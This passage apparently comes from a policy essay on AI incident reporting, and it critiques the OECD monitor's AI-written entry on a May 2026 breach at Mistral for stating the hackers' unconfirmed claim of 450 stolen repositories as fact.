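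Regulators need to hear quickly and confidentially about stolen weights, even if no one has been hurt, and there is a good case for treating the theft of valuable training code the same way. For a leaked key or a packaging error, it would be more useful for the developer to publish a few sentences after the fix on what was exposed, for how long, and which check failed. Engineers elsewhere could act on that information, and regulators wouldn't have to process a report for each incident.

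### The OECD's entry on Mistral

Some organizations already keep public records of AI incidents without any legal duty. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about each incident and adds an AI-written summary. Its entry *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* covers the May 2026 attack in which a worm reached a Mistral developer's device.

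The entry makes the case easy to find and compare with others. It names the hackers, classifies the harm as economic and reputational, and includes Mistral's statement that the attack didn't affect its core systems or user data. But it doesn't explain how the worm reached the developer's device or which precaution would have stopped it, so another company would learn little from it.

The summary also states as fact that the hackers stole 450 repositories of source code and training data, but that number is their unconfirmed claim. The monitor relied on the claim to classify the event as an incident that had caused harm, rather than a hazard that might cause harm. A researcher counting such entries would record the theft of 450 repositories as confirmed.

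The OECD labels the text as AI-generated and warns that it doesn't represent the organization's official views. It would be more useful to record who made each claim and whether the company or an independent investigator had confirmed it. The Mistral entry could then list the poisoned packages as confirmed and the 450 repositories as the hackers' claim.
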